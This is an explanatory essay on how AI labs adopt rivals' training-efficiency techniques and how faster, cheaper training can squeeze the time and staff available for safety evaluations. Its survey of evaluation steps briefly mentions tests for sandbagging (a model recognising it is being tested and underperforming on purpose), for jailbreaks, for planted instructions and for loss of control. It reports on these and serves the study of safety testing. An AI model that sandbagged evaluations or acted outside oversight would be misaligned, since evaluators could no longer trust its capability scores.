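# Copying rivals' training efficiency methods, and the safety evaluation of the models that result

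## What efficiency techniques and safety evaluations consist of

AI companies regularly adopt one another's methods for training large models more cheaply. Suppose a lab uses a method from a rival's paper, and its next model costs half as much to train as the last one. Before anyone uses the new model, the lab has to decide how much to test it. It could repeat every test it ran on the previous model, or rerun only a few, arguing that the new model is much the same but cheaper. If it instead spends the saving on a larger model, the old test results come from a weaker system than the one it is about to release.

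A training efficiency technique is a change to a model's architecture, optimiser, number format, data or training procedure that achieves the same capability with less computation or money. The originating lab is the developer that first used the technique, an adopting lab is one that later uses it, and the adoption lag is the time between the first known use and the technique's appearance in another developer's released model. Copying is distinct from competition, because a lab may cut its tests under commercial pressure without copying anything, or copy a rival's method without being in a hurry. No study appears to have isolated the effect of copying, so most evidence about rushed testing concerns competition in general.

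### How developers build a model, and where they save

Developers first pretrain a language model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which teaches it to predict the next one. This takes tens of thousands of chips or more, running for weeks or months. In post-training, they train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Developers alternate between post-training and testing, so several near-final versions may exist before they release one. For release, they combine the model with filters, monitoring and a user interface.

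Developers count training computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Because a better recipe gets more out of the same arithmetic, analysts also use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference recipe. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with a technique that doubles efficiency has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives an example in dollars. In it, a twofold gain lets a developer reach a score of 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. A lab can therefore use the same technique to train a cheaper model or a stronger one. If it trains the stronger one, it has a new level of capability to test, even if the recipe cost little.

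The main kinds of technique are these:

| Technique | How it saves | Where the saving falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of experts | A router sends each token to a few of the model's sub-networks, and the rest do no work on it | Training and running |
| Compressed attention | The model keeps its record of earlier tokens in a smaller form, so long texts take less memory | Mostly running |
| Sparse attention | The model compares each token with a selection of the earlier ones instead of all of them | Training and running, on long texts |
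| Low-precision arithmetic | Chips hold numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, and so calculate faster and move less data | Training, running or both |
| New optimisers | A better rule for adjusting the model after each batch of data reaches the same error in fewer steps | Training |
| Cheaper reinforcement learning | The procedure needs fewer or shorter attempts per lesson, or drops a helper model that scored them | Training |
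| Distillation | A model learns from another model's outputs instead of working everything out from raw data | Training, and running if the new model is smaller |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that mixture of experts improves efficiency by about a factor of two, perhaps three in the highly tuned version that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built for its V3 model. Five smaller changes to architecture, training schedule and text encoding together give less than a factor of 1.5. The essay puts the total gain from all such changes since 2018 at probably under tenfold, excluding the Transformer architecture itself and one correction to the balance of model size and data. Its author admits to having no experience of training language models, and these figures are far below other estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given performance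 halves about every eight months, and Amodei guessed at a fourfold gain per year. The essay attributes part of the gap to how gains are counted. It argues that Epoch AI's method keeps crediting old inventions with gains that appear only as models grow, and that Amodei's figure probably counts some hardware improvements twice. By Amodei's account, companies find gains of about 1.2 times frequently, twofold gains sometimes and tenfold gains occasionally, so the lab that halved its costs made a medium-sized gain.

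Low-precision arithmetic lowers the cost of each operation but leaves the number of operations roughly unchanged, so a FLOP count misses the saving. Engineers have moved from 8-bit towards 4-bit formats, and the bibliography of *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) includes work on training in both. Techniques also interfere with one another. Muon, an optimiser that appeared in a 2024 blog post, can make it harder to spread tokens evenly over the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026). A lab that combines two methods published by others may therefore get a model with quirks that neither originating lab saw.

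Savings in training and savings in running should be considered separately. A new optimiser shortens the training run, but the finished model costs as much to run as before. Distillation often lowers running costs without making training cheaper, because a company first trains a large, expensive model and then teaches a small one to imitate it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs at a fixed level of quality, about threefold a year, to distillation. Lower running costs also let evaluators make more test attempts for the same money. Training savings don't directly help evaluators, but they let the developer build the next model sooner or make it bigger.

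Copying a training method is different from copying a model's outputs, which is called distillation. A lab that adopts a rival's optimiser applies it to its own data and acquires none of what the rival's model learned. In distillation, the lab sends the rival's model millions of questions and trains on the answers, so its own model picks up some of the rival model's behaviour, which may include its faults. Both save money, but distillation also makes the rival model's safety record relevant to a tester.

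### The steps of a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation is a set of tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The developer runs these tests to decide whether and how people may use the model, and reports the results in a system card, which some companies call a model card or safety report.

People have to decide what to test for before any test can run, and extra chips do not speed up that kind of judgement. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google says that for harmful manipulation it concentrated on the high-risk domains its internal experts considered least remote, and it calls its threshold for that risk exploratory. (FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.)

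Next are automated capability tests, which are sets of questions and simulated tasks that a computer can administer and often mark. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists Anthropic's biology tests for Claude Opus 4, which included questions on bioweapons knowledge, virology problems with images, and attempts to evade DNA suppliers' screening of orders. A developer with spare chips can run such tests in parallel and get scores quickly. The scores mean little if the questions were in the model's training data, which becomes more likely the more often developers reuse a test. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which outside bodies, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test a small Gemini model on confidential questions inside a cryptographically sealed environment.

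A model can also score low because testers failed to draw out its full ability, a task known as elicitation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what a malicious user could manage. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples of elicitation methods, including more computation per answer, tools, supporting software around the model, additional training and better prompts. Some developers also allow five attempts at each problem and count one success as a pass. Computers can make these attempts, but finding out which prompts and tools suit an unfamiliar model still takes skilled people. A model built with newly copied training methods may well be unfamiliar.

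In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model and judge whether it would work. Outside evaluators tested Gemini 3 Pro on chemical and biological risk scenarios and concluded that it might save time for technically trained users, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3*. Such a conclusion is hard to reach with automated grading because it depends on what a trained person could have done without the model.

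Human uplift studies measure that difference directly by giving some people the AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one such study by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices worked through eight sets of biosecurity tasks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models helped, though unevenly across disciplines. Uplift studies are the hardest step to speed up because researchers have to find participants and give them time to do the work.

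Tests of behaviour and safeguards measure what the model does rather than what it can do. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a set of harmful requests that the model should refuse, a collection of "jailbreak" templates (wordings meant to get round a refusal) and AgentDojo, a test suite for hidden instructions planted in material that the model reads while carrying out a task. Most of this testing is automated, but the templates cover only tricks that are already known, so developers also pay people to invent new ones.

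Outside testers repeat or extend parts of the work, and they depend on the access the developer gives them. The testing window is the time they have with a near-final model before its release or internal use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most privileged outside evaluators could query the model with its safety filters off but could not inspect its internals. Google gave them higher usage limits than its customers had, and the longest continuous access lasted between three and five weeks. xAI gave its outside testers an early version of Grok 4.20, so their findings apply to the released model only to the extent that later training did not change the relevant behaviour.

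The release decision draws on all of this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further protection, procedures for detecting when a model reaches them, and plans for reducing the risk if it does. Some developers also write a safety case, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes as a convincing, evidence-backed argument that the risk of harm stays within an acceptable bound. Someone other than the writer should try to find flaws in that argument.

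Because an evaluation includes human work as well as machine work, adding chips can shorten it only so much. Suppose, for illustration, that automated tests take four days and the human steps after them take four weeks. Doubling the number of chips would save two days out of thirty-two.

### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers its flagship model of autumn 2026, runs to 217 pages, against 14 for the model card. It begins with protections: training data, filters at the time of use, monitoring of accounts after launch, monitoring of the model's own actions, and a programme that gives trusted users early access. The risk assessments follow, with twelve pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, seven on cyberattacks and fifteen on harmful manipulation. Each chapter presents threat models, an assessment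 against Google's thresholds, the work of independent testers and a conclusion, in that order. The weapons chapter has a separate passage on whether the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

Eight pages on safeguards cover how much harmful use the filters catch and how well they withstand jailbreaks. The part on loss of control, meaning a model that acts against or outside its developers' oversight, runs from page 63 to past page 90. Google finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research by its models, though they automate some components of the work. It then spends eleven pages on a "holistic" assessment of loss of control, including the assumptions behind its argument. People have to write an assessment like that, using test scores as one input.

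After its safety evaluation, Google could not rule out that Argon without its protections approaches the thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons information, or a further level for stealth and situational awareness, according to the executive summary quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google added protections and released the model first to selected cyber defenders. It also took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access scheme, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, and thousands of its employees were already using the model.

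A long report can still be a poor one. thezvi often could not tell what a score in the report meant, and noticed that Google switched between older models for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead. He also warns that holistic assessments work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. Such assessments appeal to a lab in a hurry because they require no fixed minimum of work.

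### Where fast adoption could weaken testing

Copying efficiency techniques can affect safety evaluation most directly by reducing the time available for it. If a copied technique brings the next model forward by two months, automated tests can keep up, but red-teamers and uplift studies need as long as they did before. The developer can use the money it saved to hire more testers, or it can let the testing period shrink. A rival's launch date can also shorten the testing period, even when the developer has copied nothing.

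Earlier results may also lose their validity. By late October 2026, Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a successor to Argon with safeguards that build on Argon's. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports new figures for Carbon, so Google reran at least some tests. In a test of planted instructions, Carbon resisted every attack, while 0.7% had succeeded against Argon. Google was following up its own model, and a lab that has swapped in another lab's architecture or optimiser has less reason to assume that its old results still describe its current model.

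The remaining weakness is in re-evaluation triggers, the conditions in a company policy or law that require a new safety evaluation. A lab that reaches the same capability with half the FLOP may stay below a trigger set by training computation. If the trigger is a gain in capability, the lab has to run some of the tests to find out whether it must run the rest.

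## How methods pass between labs, and how fast

A lab that wants a rival's method can read the paper, reverse-engineer the published model, hire someone who has used the method, or guess at it from the rival's products. The route determines how much the lab still has to work out for itself, and therefore how long the work takes. The engineering, the training run and any safety evaluation must all fit within the adoption lag.

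### Papers

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, released its model GLM-5 in February 2026. The technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), is unusually open about adopting a rival's technique, DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In this technique, a small component called the indexer scores earlier tokens to select which ones the model attends to. DeepSeek had published the mechanism and a two-stage recipe for adding it to a model already trained with ordinary attention. Z.ai also knew the switch could work, because DeepSeek's experimental version had matched its predecessor's benchmark scores.

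Z.ai could not know from the paper how much training its own model would need. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens to switch to the new attention. Z.ai used 20 billion, about 2% as many, and then fine-tuned two versions of its model on the same data, one with the new attention and one with the older kind. The two versions tied on training loss and benchmarks. According to the report, the new attention reduces attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long texts. The benchmark results are evidence about the versions' ability, but they don't show whether both refuse the same requests.

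Labs that adopted the Muon optimiser had more problems left to solve. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model. *Dion* (2025) works out what would happen if Muon were used in a run the size of Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. In theory Muon adds only 0.5% to the computation, but that assumes no chip repeats another's work. The software available at the time would have repeated it across the 8 × 128 chips that share the same layers in Meta's layout. A lab of Meta's size would have had to rewrite the software, and dividing the work more finely meant sending much more data between chips.

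Muon also needs fitting to the architecture. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes trials on two mixture-of-experts designs, one of them Nvidia's Nemotron Nano. Muon matched or beat AdamW, the standard optimiser, and kept improving when the researchers used more text for each adjustment to the model. But they found, only by trying, that one kind of layer trained better with AdamW. The trials went up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴, more than eighty times as much, so a lab working at that scale with a similar design would have to extrapolate or pay for its own trials.

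Such repairs can go on for years. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* cites a blog post on "silent expert death" and a paper on keeping very sparse mixtures stable, both from 2026. Citations are weak evidence of adoption, though. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites the Muon post, its code repository and the report on Kimi K2, but those citations alone show only that somebody at Arcee, an American developer, knew of the work.

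### Open weights and code

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can examine its architecture directly instead of relying on a description. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the layout of DeepSeek-V4-Flash layer by layer. Of the 41 layers that cover the whole text, 21 use an indexer to pick 512 entries, and the other 20 read a stored record of the text compressed 128 to 1. The researchers ran the model on two Nvidia chips and added their own attention method to DeepSeek's. Accuracy on their test rose from 79.1% to 82.1%.

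*SparDA* (2026) describes similar work on GLM-5.1, Z.ai's next model. The researchers left its 754 billion parameters unchanged and trained only a small added part that predicts which tokens the next layer will select. They also independently confirm that GLM-5.1 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention. So within months the technique had spread from DeepSeek to Z.ai and then, through Z.ai's weights, to researchers who work for neither company.

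A model's weights don't contain its training data, training schedule or failed experiments. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) points out that DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with more documentation than usual but without the training data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project to rebuild the missing parts of the pipeline.

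A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology was faster. On 25 January 2025, five days after DeepSeek released R1, it published a small replication of R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The group started from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made by Alibaba's Qwen team and trained it on 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's score rose from 16.7% to 33.3% on AIME, a competition for strong school students, and from 52.4% to 77.2% on the MATH test. As with R1-Zero, its answers grew longer and it began to check its own work.

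The copy was partial. DeepSeek had started from a model with 671 billion parameters, and R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME. The Hong Kong group also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, an older one called PPO. Five days is so short that I'd guess some of the equipment and code was already in place, though

Mercer and colleagues don't discuss how methods pass between labs, but they report other researchers' remark that similar attempts two years earlier had gone much worse, presumably because the base models were weaker. A lab with a poor base model may therefore gain little from a good training method.

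### People who change employer

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists staff moves and gossip among the ways methods leak out of leading labs, and gives the example of researchers going from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI. Other researchers move in the opposite direction, and the large American labs pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If researchers follow the pay, staff moves carry knowledge towards the labs with the most chips at least as much as away from them.

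A recruit can tell a new employer which experiments failed, which papers seldom report. The recruit may also remember what went wrong in the old employer's safety tests. But the new employer has different chips, data and code, so it still has to test any method the recruit brings. Epoch AI notes that Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, spend much more computation on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if borrowed know-how could replace the experiments. Nobody seems to have published a dated case of an efficiency technique arriving with a particular person, and neither employer has much reason to record one.

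### Guesses from products and prices

Rivals learn from a new product that something is possible, even if the developer explains nothing. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, among other examples. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design came close to matching its performance within seven months, scoring about 80% compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed with their own within months.

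Epoch AI's writer has also heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1 in September 2024. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025. If the story is true, working out the method took about two weeks and everything else, including the safety evaluation, took about five months. Epoch AI estimates that even a lab that understood a rival's method at once would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

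Prices are much weaker evidence of copying. *The AI Race Just Got Awkward*, an unsigned post published on insufferable.dev in September 2026, claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI had copied DeepSeek's methods for compressing the cache, the record a model keeps of text it has already processed. According to the post, DeepSeek cut the cache from 389 gigabytes per million tokens in its first model to 0.89 in V4.1-Flash. As evidence, the post cites the lower prices both companies then charged for reading cached text. Anthropic's price fell from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's fell from $0.50 to $0.10 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

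But ordinary input became cheaper too, from $5 to $4 at Anthropic and from $5 to $2 at OpenAI. Both companies used to charge a tenth of the input price for cached text, and both now charge a twentieth. So only a halving needs an explanation specific to the cache, and that is far smaller than a 437-fold compression. A smaller model, newer chips, a lower profit margin or a compression method that the companies developed themselves could account for it. The identical ratio looks to me like competitive price matching, which doesn't require either company to copy the other's methods.

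The blog calls the prices proof of adoption, but it offers no statement from either company and no measurement of either model's cache, so the claim remains unconfirmed. At most, the prices suggest that cached text has become cheaper to serve. The blog's story is still plausible, since Z.ai changed its model's attention with only 20 billion tokens of extra training.

Outsiders usually struggle to prove that a closed lab has adopted a method, because they can't inspect the weights and an optimiser leaves no obvious mark on what a model writes. Training on a rival's outputs does leave traces. Analysts compare the words that different models tend to use and draw up family trees, though Epoch AI is unsure how much to conclude from them. Two labs that read the same papers may also arrive at the same design separately. To tell copying from independent invention, an investigator would need dated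 internal records or engineers willing to talk.

### Adoptions with known dates

The release dates of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 in this table come from Epoch AI.

| Technique | Earlier use | Later use by others | Lag | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025, after an experimental version | GLM-5, 11 February 2026 | At least 10 weeks | *GLM-5* |
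| DeepSeek's compressed attention (MLA) | DeepSeek, 2024 | GLM-5, 11 February 2026, as the base for sparse attention | Over a year | *GLM-5* |
| Muon optimiser | Blog post, 2024 | Moonshot AI's 16-billion-parameter model, early 2025 | Under 16 months | *Dion* |
| Mixture of experts | Google's translation model GShard, 2020 | Mistral AI's Mixtral, January 2024; DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Three to five years | Mercer and colleagues |
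| Reinforcement learning as in R1-Zero | DeepSeek, 20 January 2025 | Hong Kong group's 7-billion-parameter model, 25 January 2025 | 5 days | Mercer and colleagues |

Only the GLM-5 rows show a commercial lab documenting its use of a direct rival's technique. Muon came from individual researchers, and the Hong Kong group was academic. The sample also over-represents labs that publish and attempts that succeeded, because labs rarely disclose that they tried a rival's method and dropped it. Lags counted from an announcement are also too short. OpenAI, for example, had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

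If Z.ai had begun only when DeepSeek-V3.2 came out, it would have had ten weeks to adapt the model, complete its post-training and evaluate its safety. The experimental version gave it a head start of unknown length.

### How much an adopter gains

Expressed as yearly gains, the rival estimates are about 1.3 times in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2.8 times from Epoch AI, and four times from Amodei. The 1.3 figure covers the learning algorithm alone.

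Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate what all developers share from what each keeps to itself. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They estimated each model's training computation from its size and the amount of text it was trained on, and fitted this equation:

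log-odds of a correct answer = constant + β × log(training computation) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures what developers in general gained over time. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, the gain was equivalent to 7.5 times as much computation. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain was a little over threefold a year, close to the higher estimates. The period effect includes copied techniques once most developers use them, as well as inventions that several labs made independently, and the regression can't separate the two.

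The developer effect captures lasting advantages. The study estimates that DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times. These advantages include good datasets and the use of stronger models as teachers, so Microsoft's training methods may be far less than 60 times better. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for computation and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th from the same developers. Apparently, labs get uneven results even from methods they already have, or they build some models for purposes that the exam doesn't measure.

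For the strongest models, computation mattered far more than anything a lab could have copied. It accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last, and the computation behind the top models grew about 5,000-fold. Efficiency made more difference at lower levels of performance, where the computation major developers needed for a modest score on the exam fell 50-fold. Copying is therefore more likely to put a known capability into a small, cheap model than to set a record. The data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models were released, and cover mainly one exam.

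In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the move to the Transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured combined gain was a factor of 7.9. A lab that combines methods from several papers should therefore expect a smaller saving than the papers' separate results imply.

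The researchers attribute most of the remaining progress to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run: the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. By extrapolation, the two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. If it holds, the same technique can help a large adopter more than the small lab that invented it, and the adopter may not learn how much more from small-scale trials. Evaluators may therefore have planned their tests for a smaller jump.

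*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates the sources of savings in nanochat, a small public training project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. It roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the machines, and 8 from better data. Leaving out hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or a bit under twofold a year. That is well below Epoch AI's rate, but GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and Gundlach and colleagues would expect smaller gains for small models.

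Some parts of that saving spread more easily than others. Anyone can read about a better algorithm, and nanochat's data came from a public collection, but labs have to redo the tuning for each new set of chips. Leading companies also pay experts to write training data and keep it private, so a rival can't get it by copying published methods.

### Gaps in capability

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap is 8 points on its capability index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5 shows that a lab can adopt a method quickly and still be well behind the frontier, so the four-month gap doesn't measure how long methods take to spread. Z.ai released GLM-5 ten weeks after DeepSeek-V3.2 and used DeepSeek's newest attention method in it. GLM-5 scored 146.6 on the index, almost the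 same as DeepSeek-V3.2 and below the 150 of GPT-5, which was already six months old, though the margins of error overlap.

A lab can also catch up without adopting another lab's training methods, by buying more chips, inventing its own methods or training on a rival's outputs. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports two competing explanations for China's progress. The FBI and two other US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models' answers, an accusation China's foreign ministry calls groundless. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, credits cheaper attention methods that Chinese labs developed because they were short of chips. If Burke is right, efficiency techniques would pass from the trailing Chinese labs to the leading American ones.

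Leaderboards have the same limitation. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth shrank by 66%. Developers improved most where they had lagged. An extra 10 points of deficit was associated with an extra 4.8 points of improvement at the next release.

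Copying would produce this pattern, but so would diminishing returns, the mechanism in the study's theory. Developers also kept some distinct strengths and weaknesses, which is slight evidence against wholesale copying, though labs using the same training methods on different data could also differ like this. The study is about competition and doesn't trace any technique from one lab to another.

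*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how countries, rather than companies, catch up with a leader. The follower's monthly progress equals its own research plus a fixed share of the remaining gap, which represents knowledge spreading from the leader. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower that relied only on its own steady research would close a six-month gap in about six months. Needing twelve implies that it slows down once there is less to learn from the leader, so most of its earlier progress must have come from the leader's knowledge. In the model, that knowledge accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the outset.

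The 81% follows from the two assumed durations. Gan takes them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative. In a simpler version of the model, shortening the lead from six months to four raises the share to 94%, and lengthening it to eight months lowers the share to 58%. The spreading term covers every kind of knowledge that reaches the follower, so the share due to copied efficiency techniques could be much smaller.

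## How a cheaper method changes the time left for testing

A developer that halves its training time by copying a technique can leave its tests unchanged. Whether testing suffers depends on how the developer uses the saving. It can release the model earlier, use the same computation to train a stronger model, train more models, or put the time and money into tests. The lab that invented the technique has the same choices. Copying matters because it gives more labs the saving and may reduce the inventor's lead.

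### A worked example

Take an invented lab that builds one model at a time. Each model takes 120 days: 70 of training, 20 of adjustment and 30 of testing. The lab then copies a technique that halves the training time. Its next model takes 35 + 20 + 30 = 85 days, and the testers still have it for 30 of them. (Google's outside testers had roughly as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

The lab now finishes a model every 85 days instead of every 120, which raises its output by 41%, from 3.0 models a year to about 4.3. With the same number of testers, each model gets 29% less staff time. The testing window is as long as before, but testers now have 55 days between windows, down from 90, to write new questions, build tools and study earlier results. A system card that gave only the length of the window would not show this reduction.

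The loss depends on the size of the gain. A gain of 1.2 times, which Amodei describes as common, cuts training to 58 days and staff time per model by about 10%. A tenfold gain cuts training to a week and staff time per model by just over half. Testing also takes up a growing share of the schedule, from 25% of the original cycle to 35% after the halving and 53% after the tenfold gain, which a manager looking for the next saving will notice even without pressure from a rival.

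The table compares the lab's options. Tester time per model is the number of testers multiplied by the days between models, shown as a percentage of the original lab's figure.

| What the lab does | Days per model | Testing window | Tester time per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the old method | 120 | 30 days | 100% |
| Releases earlier | 85 | 30 days | 71% |
| Trains a stronger model for the full 70 days | 120 | 30 days | 100% |
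| Trains two models in the 70 days and tests them together | 120 for the pair | 30 days, shared | 50% each |
| Releases earlier, with 10 more days of testing | 95 | 40 days | 79% |
| Puts all 35 days into testing | 120 | 65 days | 100% |
| Releases earlier and hires 41% more testers | 85 | 30 days | 100% |

Ten more days of testing lengthen the window by a third, but tester time per model falls by a fifth, so the window alone is a poor measure of effort. The stronger model gets as much tester time as its predecessor, though there is more to test. Putting all 35 days into testing adds no staff time either, but it lets people do more of their work on the actual model, which helps red-teamers and makes room for an uplift study.

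Adopting a technique also takes work, as the example of Muon showed. If integration adds 35 days to the first model, the lab saves no time until the second. The greater danger is that managers will set a launch date that assumes the technique will save time on schedule. If they announce a launch on day 85 and keep that date when integration overruns by 15 days, the testers have only 15 days left, because testing comes last. Any overrun can shorten testing, but overruns are more likely when a technique is new to the lab.

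Labs can also train the next model while they test the last one. With one group of chips and one team of testers, the longest stage then determines how often the lab can finish a model. If that stage is training, halving it from 70 days to 35 doubles the number of models and halves the tester time available for each. The gap between testing windows falls from 40 days to five. So 29% is a low estimate for a lab that overlaps training and testing. It is too high for a lab whose pace depends on something other than training, such as a shortage of people for post-training.

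### Spending the saving on tests

A lack of money is unlikely to stop a lab from keeping up its testing. If the cost of training each model falls from $100 million to $50 million, the invented lab's training bill drops from about $304 million a year to about $215 million, even though it trains more models. To keep tester time per model constant, the lab has to expand its team of testers from 20 to 28. At a junior researcher's pay of $350,000 a year, the eight extra testers cost $2.8 million a year. Biosecurity specialists may cost more and take months to find, but the savings on training would cover their pay many times over.

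Cheaper training also makes comparison models affordable. Suppose a run costs 100 units with the old recipe and 50 with the new one. For the old price, the lab can train the new model twice from different random starting points and learn how much its safety results vary by chance. The saving doesn't cover a full-size comparison model trained with the old recipe, which would bring the total to 150, but one trained with a tenth of the computation would cost only 10. Training a model with each recipe at that smaller scale could show whether the new recipe changes, say, how often a model refuses harmful requests. Z.ai could have run the same comparison on its two attention versions.

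The lab could also use the freed chips to repeat tests. If a model misbehaves in 1% of attempts, a test with 100 attempts has a 37% chance of missing the problem. With 500 attempts, the chance is under 1%. The lab could also use the chips for elicitation. Without the saving, the main training run would have occupied them for another 35 days.

A lab that adopts a rival's method can therefore end up with better tests than it had before, but only if it decides to improve them, and labs usually give more resources to capability. In Gan's model of how countries catch up, a frontier lab working at full speed gives 50% of its chips to capability research and 5% to safety research. These percentages are assumptions rather than measurements. A lab that divided its freed chips in the same proportions would give capability research ten times as many as safety research.

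### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety a developer will choose when a rival is close behind. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

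Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If it barely wins, it succeeds with a probability of about *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader once the two are equal, so the leader can afford

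*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

At an enmity of 1, the leader can give up exactly its lead. A lead of 0.4 permits safety of 0.4, with a 60% chance of disaster. If the follower copies the leader's technique and cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader can afford safety of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. With less enmity, the same copying does less harm:

| Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.4 | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.1 |
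| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The effect also depends on who copies whom. The lead doesn't change if a technique adds equally to both teams' capabilities, but it grows if the leader copies from the follower, and the leader can then do more safety work without losing it. That would apply to American labs adopting attention methods from Chinese labs that trail them.

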